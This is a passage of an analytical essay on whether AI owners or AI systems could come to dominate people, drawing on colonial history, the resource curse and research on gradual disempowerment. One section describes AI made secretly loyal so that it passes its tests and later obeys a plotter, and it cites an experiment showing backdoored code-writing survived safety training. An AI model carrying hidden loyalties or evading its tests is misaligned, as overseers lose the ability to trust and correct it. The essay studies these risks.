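Americans at first mostly bought land from Native nations, and later mostly fought them for it. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) explains the change by the relative costs of fighting and negotiating. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains why those costs changed. Many eastern tribes farmed, and their neighbours recognised their rights to particular land, so a buyer knew whom to pay. On the Plains, people followed the bison and found it harder to enforce a claim to any one place.

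The other reason was the standing army that the federal government set up during the Mexican War of the 1840s. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, there were far more treaties than battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and more battles than treaties over the next three decades. Before the standing army, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia, so they had good reason to negotiate. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to send soldiers at the expense of taxpayers elsewhere. Officers also gained promotions and larger budgets from fighting. In 1866 General Sherman complained that he couldn't see how to make "a decent excuse for an Indian war".

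Force became cheaper for the people who decided to use it, but not for the country. Owners of AI companies would be in the same position as the settlers if the public paid for the police and soldiers who protected their property.

The evidence for the army's role is weaker than the dates make it look. The United States already had regular soldiers in the 1790s, and its long war against the Seminoles in Florida began in 1835. After the Civil War, Congress cut the army by more than half between 1867 and the mid-1870s, but the fighting on the Plains continued. The historian Robert Wooster notes that Americans had long seen a large standing army as a burden on taxpayers and a threat to liberty.

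The count of treaties is also misleading. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, partly because the House of Representatives resented the Senate's control over treaties, but officials went on negotiating land cessions, now called "agreements". The Plains wars also coincided with railways, gold rushes and a huge growth in the settler population, so it is hard to tell how much the army contributed.

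### Purchases under threat

Many of the treaties were not free exchanges. Kades accepts that the United States took little land by direct force, but thinks raiding and trading were not the only options. Officials mixed purchase with bluff, fraud and threats to get land as cheaply as they could.

War with Native peoples was expensive and deadly for colonists. During King Philip's War in 1676, Native fighters destroyed or damaged more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony, and one in twelve of the colony's men died. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress that it could get Native land "by purchase at less expense" than by war. Kades illustrates the bargaining over land with a game in which a peaceful sale creates 10 units of gain for the two sides to divide.

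| | Native nation bargains hard | Native nation gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **United States bargains hard** | War: 2 for the US, 0 for the nation | 9 for the US, 1 for the nation |
| **United States gives way** | 3 for the US, 7 for the nation | 5 each |

War wastes 8 of the 10 units. If a Native nation would hold firm, the United States did better to give way and take 3 units than to fight for 2, so its threats weren't fully credible. It therefore had much to gain from convincing the nation that it would fight. The United States also kept out competing buyers. The Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) that only the federal government could acquire Native land, so sellers couldn't play one buyer off against another.

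*The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) tested a theory of such bargaining on American treaties and concluded that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid. *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models how this could work. Settlers first choose how much violence to use, and Indigenous people choose how much to resist. The settlers then offer a price, and there is war if the Indigenous people refuse it. Settlers use some violence even when they expect to buy, because it lowers the price Indigenous people will accept. When support from activists makes resistance easier, settlers use less violence and pay a higher price.

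The calculation should therefore probably include an option between trade and exploitation, in which the stronger party pays but first makes it dangerous to refuse. An observer counting sales would record this as trade.

Kades also explains why the price kept falling even where nobody fought. European diseases killed most of the people they reached, and the Native population of New England fell from about 70,000 in 1600 to under 12,000 by 1675. Settlers' farms and hunting drove away the deer, which made the surrounding land less useful to the people who still owned it, so even a village that settlers ignored could lose its livelihood. Policy encouraged this by drawing settlers to the frontier in compact groups, but a village could be ruined without anyone intending it.

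Kades's claim that massacres were rare is less well supported. Kades cites an estimate of about 5,200 Native deaths from violence in total, but the historian Benjamin Madley has counted at least 9,000 such deaths in California alone between 1846 and 1873.

### Reservations

The US government considered forced labour for Plains Indians but chose to confine them. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemic against federal policy, reports that Grenville Dodge, chief engineer of the Union Pacific railway, proposed making captured Indians level the ground for the tracks while soldiers kept them working and stopped them from escaping. The government rejected the idea, and the railway hired mainly Irish immigrants and Civil War veterans instead. Workers were in demand, but captives who could ride and knew the country would have been very expensive to guard, and other people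 would do the work for wages.

Sherman thought all the Indians would have to be killed or "maintained as a species of paupers". The destruction of the bison made the second option cheaper. Commercial hunters, who could get up to $3.50 for a hide, had killed nearly all the herds by 1882, and General Sheridan welcomed this as a way to bring peace. People who could no longer feed themselves had to stay near the government's rations, which reduced the need for guards. In 1876 Congress refused to feed the Sioux until they gave up the Black Hills.

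Confinement didn't protect the land Native nations had left, either. After 1887 the government divided many reservations into family plots and sold much of the remaining land to settlers. Native nations' land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934. In the calculation, this would be a shrinking q, because the stronger party still wants the land and the confined people have little power to keep it.

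### Tasmania

Tasmania fits the calculation most closely. The British settled the island in 1803 and eventually sent more than 70,000 convicts there, so farmers had little need for Aboriginal workers. The farmers wanted grassland for sheep, and in the 1820s their flocks spread across Aboriginal hunting grounds. In the war that followed, Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed many more Aboriginal people.

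In 1830 the governor tried to capture the remaining Aboriginal people by sending a line of about 2,200 men across the settled districts. It cost roughly half the colony's yearly budget, and the men caught two people. George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, then succeeded at a small fraction of the cost. He travelled with Aboriginal companions and over several years persuaded about 200 people to leave, apparently by letting them believe that they could return. The colony sent them to Flinders Island, where the sea did more than guards to keep them from leaving. Most of them died there, many from respiratory disease. In 1847 the colony moved the last 47 back to the main island.

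Guive's *The case for AI property rights* calls Tasmania the most plausible case of a total expropriation that was clearly rational for those who carried it out. Robinson negotiated with the Tasmanians and the colony didn't keep its side of the agreement, which contradicts the paper's claim that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

The British government cared whether Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, but much less whether they were free. The colonial secretary warned in 1830 that their extinction would leave an "indelible stain" on the government's reputation, and the colony paid for food and religious teaching on Flinders Island.

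Seal hunters on the islands to the north did want Aboriginal labour. They abducted or bargained for Aboriginal women, who were skilled at catching seals and seabirds, and many of the hunters treated them brutally. Many of today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend from those women. So in this case the exploited group left more surviving descendants, though the numbers were very small and the hunters wanted wives as well as labour.

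### What costs don't explain

The Cherokee had taken up settled farming, written a constitution and were trading with their neighbours when soldiers marched them west in 1838. Perhaps 4,000 of them died. Cotton and gold made their land valuable, but it would also have been valuable with Cherokee farmers living there and paying taxes. Many white Americans didn't want Indians as neighbours or fellow citizens on any terms, and an economic calculation leaves that out. Sherman, who regarded Indians as less than human, opposed racial mixing as well as Indian resistance.

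The government also didn't always choose the cheaper option. In 1851 the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold it 24 million acres for $1.41 million, about 6 cents an acre. The government failed to pay what it owed, and after a bad harvest in 1862 the hungry Santee went to war. According to the genealogy site Access Genealogy, three expeditions against the Sioux in the 1860s cost $10 million, about seven times the price of the land. Paying on time would have cost the government less, but the traders who had taken much of the money didn't have to pay for the war.

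These objections are weaker for an ASI than for an empire. An ASI might have no inherited contempt for anyone, and it would probably notice that a war costs seven times as much as a debt. The objections apply in full to human owners, who could use AI systems to act on any prejudices they have.

The hardest case for the calculation is one where rulers killed people whose labour they needed. In 1904 the Herero rose against German rule in what is now Namibia. Governor Theodor Leutwein opposed wiping them out because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and labourers. Berlin put General Lothar von Trotha in command, and he drove the Herero into the desert and ordered his troops to shoot any they found in the colony. Of perhaps 80,000 Herero, fewer than 20,000 survived. Berlin withdrew the order after about two months, and the army put survivors in camps as forced labourers.

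Von Trotha bore none of the loss when the colony lost labour, much as settlers in the American West bore little of the cost of the army. An ASI with its own guards would bear the loss from such a mistake itself, but owners who could call on a government's soldiers might not.

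## Would the exploiters be the people who own the AI systems?

The owners of AI companies could exploit other people long before any AI system did so for its own ends. They already have the assets, income and legal title that a misaligned system would first have to acquire. Owners only need very capable systems that follow instructions, which AI companies are trying to build.

In an episode of the television series *Love, Death & Robots*, a sentient yogurt takes power in the United States after proving more competent than the country's human rulers. According to Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain*, the Oxford political economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks the yogurt represents the elite that AI creates, which uses the machine as its tool. In a 2026 column in Mint, Kaushik Basu, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, writes that AI agents could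 turn on their makers, but he thinks it more realistic that a few super-rich people would use AI to set up a global police state. He gives no odds for either.

Very few people can control a leading AI developer. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and Fortune described its voting arrangement that month. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

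So the people who control Anthropic need not be the people who collect most of its profits. Wright's definition of a capitalist requires both control and profit, so an owner with no say or a founder with little equity would only partly meet it. The trust might well make the company more careful than ordinary shareholders would. But the public shareholders, the workers whose jobs its systems take over and the customers who depend on those systems would have almost no power to overrule the founders and trustees, except by getting the law changed.

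### Why powerful people have needed everyone else

Ordinary people have had leverage over the powerful because they worked, paid taxes, fought in armies, bought things and voted. Employers lose output when their workers strike. Governments in rich countries get nearly half their revenue from individuals' income taxes and social security contributions, so they lose money when people are too ill or too poorly educated to earn much. Armies needed men, and Britain, which introduced conscription in 1916, gave nearly all men the vote in 1918. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was still drafting young men for the Vietnam War.

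AI would weaken most of these. If machines did the work, a strike would achieve nothing, and people without wages would pay no income tax. Drones and robots could replace many soldiers. People could keep buying things only if somebody gave them money.

Votes are different, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. But a government that ignores an election result has to worry about strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who won't obey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that a state with advanced AI might predict protests and shut them down before they pressure officials. People could still have the right to vote, but a government would risk much less by ignoring the result.

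### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) is named for its prediction that states and companies that get their income from AI would lose their reason to invest in people.

Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries' government revenue to look more like that of oil states, with taxes on AI companies and their customers in place of oil. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil and Norway about 30%. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022.

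The next step is that spending on people stops paying for itself. Drago and Laine note that Silicon Valley companies offer engineers salaries, free meals and laundry service because the engineers could otherwise leave for a competitor. Governments likewise build schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, neither kind of spending would bring a return. Drago and Laine accept the objection that parents will probably always want human teachers, but ask who would pay the teachers once parents have no income and the government no longer gains from schools.

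Investment in people then falls. Drago and Laine expect companies to hire fewer beginners at first, since AI can do the simplest office work first, and then to lay off people higher up as the systems improve. They call this "pyramid replacement" and think a few firms could end up with no human employees. Governments would also face competition, since a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everybody a basic income could fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

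Finally, people without money or useful work find it harder to demand anything, so the powerful can cut their share again. In this account, that can happen without anyone being cruel, because each company saves on wages and each government puts its money where it gets the most back.

In Wright's terms, people at the end of this process would be oppressed or neglected rather than exploited. The doubtful step is the claim that governments would stop spending on people once that spending no longer brought a return, because governments already support many people from whom they expect nothing back. Drago and Laine's main evidence for this step comes from countries that depend on oil revenue.

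### What oil has done to governments

A rentier state lives on income from a resource instead of taxing its people. Such states tend to be badly governed, which is part of what political scientists call the resource curse. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some types of corruption, and is associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions. The usual explanation for why these governments last longer is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support.

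When *The Intelligence Curse* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that they didn't believe the standard story of the resource curse. Political scientists also dispute it. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that comparing oil countries with other countries is misleading, because they may differ in lasting ways that have nothing to do with oil. A kingdom that was an autocracy before anyone found oil there may have just stayed one. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found that countries didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

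Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found a resource curse that began around 1980. Most of the two centuries provide little evidence, since no country produced much oil before 1918 and only four did as late as 1949. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The gap is fivefold if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person a year count as oil producers.

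Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few large foreign companies controlled the oil industry in most poorer countries and kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the oil or forced better terms on the companies, which gave rulers the income to spend.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, later followed 36 producers whose output fell for at least ten years. Ten years after their peak, 33 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among larger producers. An old monarchy or a lasting feature of the culture can't easily explain a change that comes when oil production declines. But falling income could bring down any kind of government,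 so part of the effect may come from economic crisis rather than from rulers needing their people's taxes again.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil wealth harms democracy, an effect known as the political resource curse. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which combines the results of many studies, finds a negative link between oil and democracy that varies a good deal between regions and institutions. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson see no consensus that the curse exists, though they find substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. *Ballots over Barrels*, their study of Guyana, which began producing oil at the end of 2019, concludes that oil hasn't transformed the country's politics in the way the theory predicts.

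This is fairly good evidence that revenue from a resource helps autocrats stay in power, but much weaker evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. Drago and Laine need the second claim for their argument to apply to the democracies where most leading AI companies are based. They themselves cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that states with fairly strong democracies did not.

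### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. The VoxEU article *Norway's wealth* attributes this to Norway having been a well-functioning democracy long before it found oil. *Escaping the resource curse and the Dutch disease* also credits deliberate economic policy, strong courts and social norms. Norway saved much of its oil money in a public fund, now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

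Drago and Laine accept all this but say that few countries are as well governed as Norway. A more important difference seems to be that most Norwegians still have jobs, and around 70% of their government's revenue comes from something other than oil. Norway's government could mostly ignore the temptation to neglect its people because it still needed them. A democracy that got 90% of its taxes from AI companies would be a harder test, which no democracy has faced yet.

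Autocracies have differed too. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single ruler had governed each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

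Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. Oman's sultan came to power during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar and had good reason to win people over with clinics and schools. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would have the same effect under advanced AI. A ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones could spot a rebellion early and defeat it, and so would have less need to win people over. Even a ruler who had given in to a threat could later take the benefits away.

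Who receives the money also matters for AI. At present, AI income goes mainly to private companies, as oil income did before the 1970s. Countries that host no leading AI company may fare worst, a worry that Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* sets out in detail. Their governments could lose taxes on wages as foreign AI systems took over the work, without gaining any tax revenue from the companies. Such a government might want to look after its people but be unable to afford it. The article argues that making AI safe would not remove the problem, because the better the technology works for the country that builds it, the more it may disrupt the others.

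### Seizing power with AI

Owners and rulers might seize power before everyone else loses their leverage. In the 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. AI systems could do the work of the soldiers, officials and planners whose refusal can stop an ordinary coup.

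The simplest way to gain control of AI systems is to make them loyal to a person instead of to the law. A president or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. A more secretive plotter could hide the loyalty, so that a system passes its tests and starts taking the plotter's orders once it is running parts of the army or government. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that others could also gain control of military AI through political subversion, backdoors or cyberattacks.

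Plotters could also have much better AI than anyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who shares unrestricted access to the company's next system with a few trusted researchers and gradually begins to use it for personal ends. A company usually has a new model for some time before its customers do, and few outsiders know what the model can do during that time.

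Nobody has staged a coup like this, so the case rests mostly on reasoning about how ordinary coups fail. There is some experimental evidence that a hidden loyalty could survive the usual methods of correction. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, though this is a long way from a loyalty that works in an army.

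Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules that forbid AI systems from helping anyone seize power, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and strong security to prevent tampering. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, and governments to buy from more than one supplier. However, sharing access gives more people tools that could do harm. A rule against following unlawful orders also requires governments to accept AI that sometimes refuses, which the Pentagon was unwilling to do in its dispute with Anthropic.

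Owners could also entrench themselves without breaking any law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a company or country with a temporary lead could file an enormous number of patents or use its influence to write regulations that keep competitors out.

### Do the owners need customers?

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might destroy their own customers' income even if all of them can see it coming. This helps answer a common objection to all of this, which is that companies can't get rich if nobody can afford what they sell.

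Suppose four firms in one industry pay each worker 100 and could replace any worker with AI for 50. Workers spend 80 of every 100 they earn on the industry's goods, and anyone who loses a job finds no other income. Each replaced worker then costs the industry 80 in sales, which the firms share equally, at 20 each.

| Firms that replace one worker | Change in profit for a firm that does | Change in profit for a firm that doesn't |
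|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +30 | −20 |
| 2 | +10 | −40 |
| 3 | −10 | −60 |
| 4 | −30 | – |

Each firm gains 30 by replacing its worker, whatever the others do. So all four replace their workers, and each ends up 30 worse off than if none had. An agreement to hold back wouldn't last, because each firm would gain by breaking it. A single firm with no competitors would keep its worker, because it would bear the whole loss of 80 itself.

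In the full model, each further task is harder to hand over to AI, so firms usually stop before replacing everybody. With one set of illustrative figures, firms in a highly competitive industry still automate twice as much as would be best for the owners as a group. A basic income paid to everyone would raise the firms' sales, but it wouldn't slow automation because the gain of 30 would stay the same. A tax on profits wouldn't slow it either. A tax of 60 on each replaced worker would slow it, because each firm would then pay for the sales the other three lose.

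Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model one industry over one period, with identical firms. In the basic version, owners spend nothing on the industry's goods. Letting them spend part of their profits on those goods shrinks the problem but, in plausible cases, doesn't remove it. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be the sign of the trap, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs haven't yet reached the necessary scale. Some firms are moving in that direction. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary.

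The example also shows when the owners would stop needing their workers as customers. A worker who earns 100 and spends 80 of it at the firms costs them a net 20, while the AI costs 50. If AI cost 10, replacing all four workers would leave every firm 10 better off, even after the lost sales. With cheap enough AI, replacing the workers would therefore no longer hurt everyone, and the owners would gain at the workers' expense.

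Each firm that replaces a worker pays the AI company 50. When all four firms do this, they lose a total of 120 and the AI company takes in 200. So the trap could hurt the owners of shops and factories while enriching the owners of AI.

Once machines make everything, it is hard to see why owners would need customers. A baker gains by selling bread to a welder because the welder earned the money by doing work that somebody wanted. If people produced nothing, they could spend only what the owners had given them, directly or through taxes. An owner who hands out 100 and gets it back in exchange for bread has given away the bread. Drago and Laine expect companies that sell to the public to fade, while owners trade land, energy, computing and robots with each other and use them for their own goals, such as colonising Mars, living in luxury or guarding what they have. People's spending therefore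 gives them little protection, because competition keeps owners from preserving it while they still need it, and they no longer need it once AI is cheap enough.

### The "permanent underclass"

Many people in the AI industry expect something like this. Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, reports that most of the people she knows there think "the median person is screwed". These are one writer's acquaintances, and people who build AI may overrate what it will do. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* explains that in the 1980s, "underclass" meant poor people who lived on welfare although they could work. People now use the word for those who would gladly work but whom nobody would need.

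Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has replied to this talk that law, elections and welfare states don't simply follow ownership. American history gives this some support, because rights there have outlasted some of the conditions that helped create them. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and union membership has fallen from about a third of workers in the 1950s to about a tenth. Americans lost leverage through both changes, but they kept the vote, and their government now spends more on pensions and healthcare than it did then.

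But Americans kept working and paying taxes throughout, so this was only a partial test. The rich also did well during the period. The top income tax rate has fallen from 91% in the early 1960s to 37% now, though few people paid the 91% rate. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* warns that inequality corrodes democratic institutions by giving elites more influence, and that AI could make inequality much worse. On that view, owners could get their way without abolishing elections if they won more of the political arguments between elections.

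Pensioners are a better example for Krier's side. Most of them don't work, yet rich countries spend around 8% of GDP on public pensions, and no government proposes to take away pensioners' right to vote. If governments cared only about a return on their spending, they would cut pensions first. One answer is that younger workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to draw one, and partly because they would otherwise have to support their parents themselves. In an economy with no workers, everyone would need a pension, and there would be no wages to fund it.

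Qatar comes closer to that. Its citizens, about a tenth of its residents, receive generous benefits paid for by gas, while foreigners do most of the work. In 2021 Qatar held its first elections for two-thirds of its advisory council, and in 2024 it abolished those elections after a referendum. Qataris are rich but have very little say in how they are governed. Citizens of an AI-rich state could be comfortable in the same way for as long as their rulers wished. This would be domination in the republican sense, though many people would choose it over what has happened in Equatorial Guinea.

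Voters would also have to vote for a share of the income from AI, and it isn't certain that they would. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The workers who valued their job mainly for the pay were the most in favour of redistribution, but they made up only 26% of workers. The others mainly wanted purpose, company or status from their work, and when they expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, they became more likely than the first group to think that the political system was rigged. Jacobs notes that automation has tended to increase support for right-wing populist parties, even where governments compensated the people who lost out, and these parties often don't want larger welfare payments. A survey can't show how people would vote if most of them had lost their jobs, but it gives a reason to doubt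 that elections would ensure that the income is shared.

These doubts make timing important. *Position* argues that governments should tax AI use now, before they lose the incentive to do so, and Basu wants a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that taxing profits wouldn't slow automation, but Basu's aim is to limit the political power that comes with a fortune. A later government could repeal either tax, but repeal would be harder if people had come to rely on the money while their jobs, the taxes they paid and their ability to strike still gave them the power to defend it.

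Other critics think the owners' own position would be unstable. *Against the permanent underclass* predicts that a large and unhappy underclass will emerge for a time, but casts doubt on whether capitalists could make their rule over it permanent. Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, goes further and argues that machines would replace billionaires too, whatever shares, property or guns they held. If an AI company's systems stopped following instructions, its shares would be worth little to their owner.

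## How could AI systems themselves become the dominant class?

AI systems could become the dominant class only by gaining control from the people and governments that now run them. Owners might hand over control one decision at a time because the systems made better decisions than they did. Alternatively, systems that outnumbered people and were more capable might seize control. The first route needs fewer assumptions because it doesn't require any system to seek power.

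### Landowners and industrialists

Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of Europe's productive wealth and ran its governments. Although they had the money to build factories, canals and railways, wealth and power gradually passed to the people who ran industry. If AI systems did the work in an economy and humans lived on the profits, humans could lose their wealth and power in much the same way.

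The best returns came from new firms, and landowners couldn't buy a share of all of them. Many of these firms started small and grew by reinvesting their profits, so they needed little outside money. Investors today have the same problem, because a fund that tracks the stock market owns shares in every large listed company but in almost none of the start-ups that might replace them.

Landowners also couldn't charge industrialists as much as they charged farmers. They knew roughly what a field would yield, and tenants had few other ways to live, so rent could take nearly everything above subsistence. But they didn't know even roughly what a factory could earn. People who lent money or land to AI-run businesses might know even less about what those businesses could pay, which would leave some of the gain with the AI systems.

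Suppose people own everything at first, AI systems keep a fixed fraction of the profit on what people own, and both sides reinvest all they get at the same rate of return. Even if that fraction is small, AI systems will come to own a large share of the wealth if the economy grows enough.

| Fraction of people's profits that AI systems keep | People's share of all wealth after the economy doubles ten times | People's wealth compared with the start |
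|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 955 times as much |
| 10% | 50% | 512 times as much |
| 50% | 3% | 32 times as much |

If the world economy grows at about 3% a year, it will take more than two centuries to double ten times. If it doubled every year, it would take ten years. People get much richer in every row, but this doesn't protect them if they need something with a fixed supply, such as land. If land prices rose as fast as the economy, people in the last row could buy only about a thirtieth as much land as at the start.

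The comparison with industrialists is weak on ownership. An industrialist legally owned the factory's profits, but an AI system's earnings belong to whoever owns the system. The system could keep them only if the law let AI systems own property or if it found a way to hold money without legal ownership. Companies have little reason to build a system that keeps its own earnings. The comparison is more convincing about control. Shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do. If an AI manager understood the business far better than any human, it could decide what to build and whom to deal with while the owners kept collecting dividends.

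Landowners also lost their position slowly. According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, more than half of Britain's richest people were landowners until about 1880, a century after the first cotton mills. The House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911. Human owners might likewise keep political power long after their economic role shrinks, unless the change comes much faster.

### Gradual disempowerment

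In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity as a whole could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them less visibly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. AI could remove that need, and nobody has seen how an economy or a state behaves when it doesn't need people.

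Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and workers receive about 60% of GDP as income. Firms mostly make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI systems did the work, more and more of the economy could consist of AI-run firms supplying each other with data centres and power plants. People might still live comfortably on dividends or benefits, but they would have less and less influence over what the economy produced. In a worse case, which Korinek and Stiglitz describe, machines would outbid people for land and energy. People might then be unable to afford enough food, even though entertainment and other things that took only thinking to produce were cheap and plentiful.

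On culture, Kulveit and colleagues borrow from evolutionary theory and treat ideas as needing human hosts to survive. An ideology that ruined everyone who believed it tended to disappear along with its believers, which limited how harmful it could become. AI systems that write, recommend and summarise could keep such an ideology going without human believers. An early and mostly harmless example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and unrelated models could later take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This part of the argument seems the weakest, because an idea that AI systems repeat to each other does little damage unless they also act on it or persuade people to.

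Governments could lose touch with people through the law as well as through taxes and armies. If AI systems drafted laws, interpreted them and advised politicians on them, the laws might become too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI's help. People would still vote and ministers would still sign laws, but the ministers' signatures could become a formality, like the British monarch's approval of new laws, which no monarch has refused since 1708.

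People who lose influence in one area might try to regain it through another, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would often just move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for money, while it no longer depends on them for taxes. If they ask it to protect them from manipulative AI-made media, it gains power over what they read. Companies can also use influence in one area to gain it in another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public opinion, and AI companies could do the same to hold off regulation.

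Competition makes this harder to stop. A firm that had people check every decision could lose customers to one that didn't, and a state that relied on human officials might fall behind its rivals.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback loops in this account all make matters worse, and that it leaves out most of politics, including the movements and conflicts that have pushed back against earlier technologies. Jedlička expects serious conflict before people lose control, perhaps even before very advanced AI exists. Expecting to lose control could change what people do, just as a bank can fail because enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money.

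*Gradual Disempowerment* considers resistance, but mainly predicts that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. British history suggests that this isn't always true. Parliament limited working hours in textile factories in 1833 and 1847, although the owners complained about foreign competition. But the factories couldn't run without their workers, who could strike. The Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines, were less successful. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them in 1812, and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing while people still have work to withhold.

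There is also a dispute about what would count as losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. On this view, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. A company that let AI run its warehouses but could return to human managers within a month would have given up little. If nobody still knew how to run a warehouse, the company would have given up much more, even though its legal rights would be the same.

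*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Airline passengers, for example, choose where to go although they can't fly the plane. But they rely on pilots who also want to land safely and on regulators who can ground an airline. A similar arrangement with AI would work only if somebody could do the regulators' job for systems that no human fully understood.

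Gradual disempowerment might also be hard to recognise at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. During the first stage, some people would simply seem to be pulling ahead of others. Those who fell behind would have good reason to blame the owners of AI, even if the owners were starting to lose control too.

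### Owners with nothing to do

Borretti explains how the owners themselves could lose their place. In this scenario, AI systems and robots do all the work and a government enforces property rights. Between them is a thin layer of shareholders, who no longer manage anything because AI does it better. Old aristocracies at least supplied army officers, but here the machines would also do the fighting, so neither they nor the government would need the shareholders.

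The owners would be safe until the government wanted something they refused to give, most likely in a war. If the government seized an aircraft maker today, engineers might leave and investors would take their money elsewhere, which is one reason countries that respect property tend to do better. Obedient AI systems would keep working for the new owner. Borretti compares them to bees, which go back to work after somebody takes their honey. The owners would have no army, and the people who had already lost their jobs would be unlikely to defend them.

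Borretti admits that the argument depends on how much political power the rich have, and thinks they have little. A 1952 case gives some reason to doubt this. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, who returned the mills. The owners needed no army because Truman accepted the ruling. A president whose country was fighting for its survival, the case Borretti has in mind, might not accept such a ruling.

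Governments would be next. Human leaders need sleep, and they take hours to understand what an AI system could grasp in seconds. Borretti expects leaders to end up choosing from options the AI prepared, while the AI could already predict their choice. This could happen even if nobody wanted it, because in a war, states that kept people in charge would lose to states that left more to AI.

But governments don't always give up human control for speed. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either side, and neither can easily check that the other is keeping it. Still, it shows that rivals can agree to leave some decisions to people. Such agreements would remove part of the pressure that Borretti's argument depends on.

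### A sudden takeover

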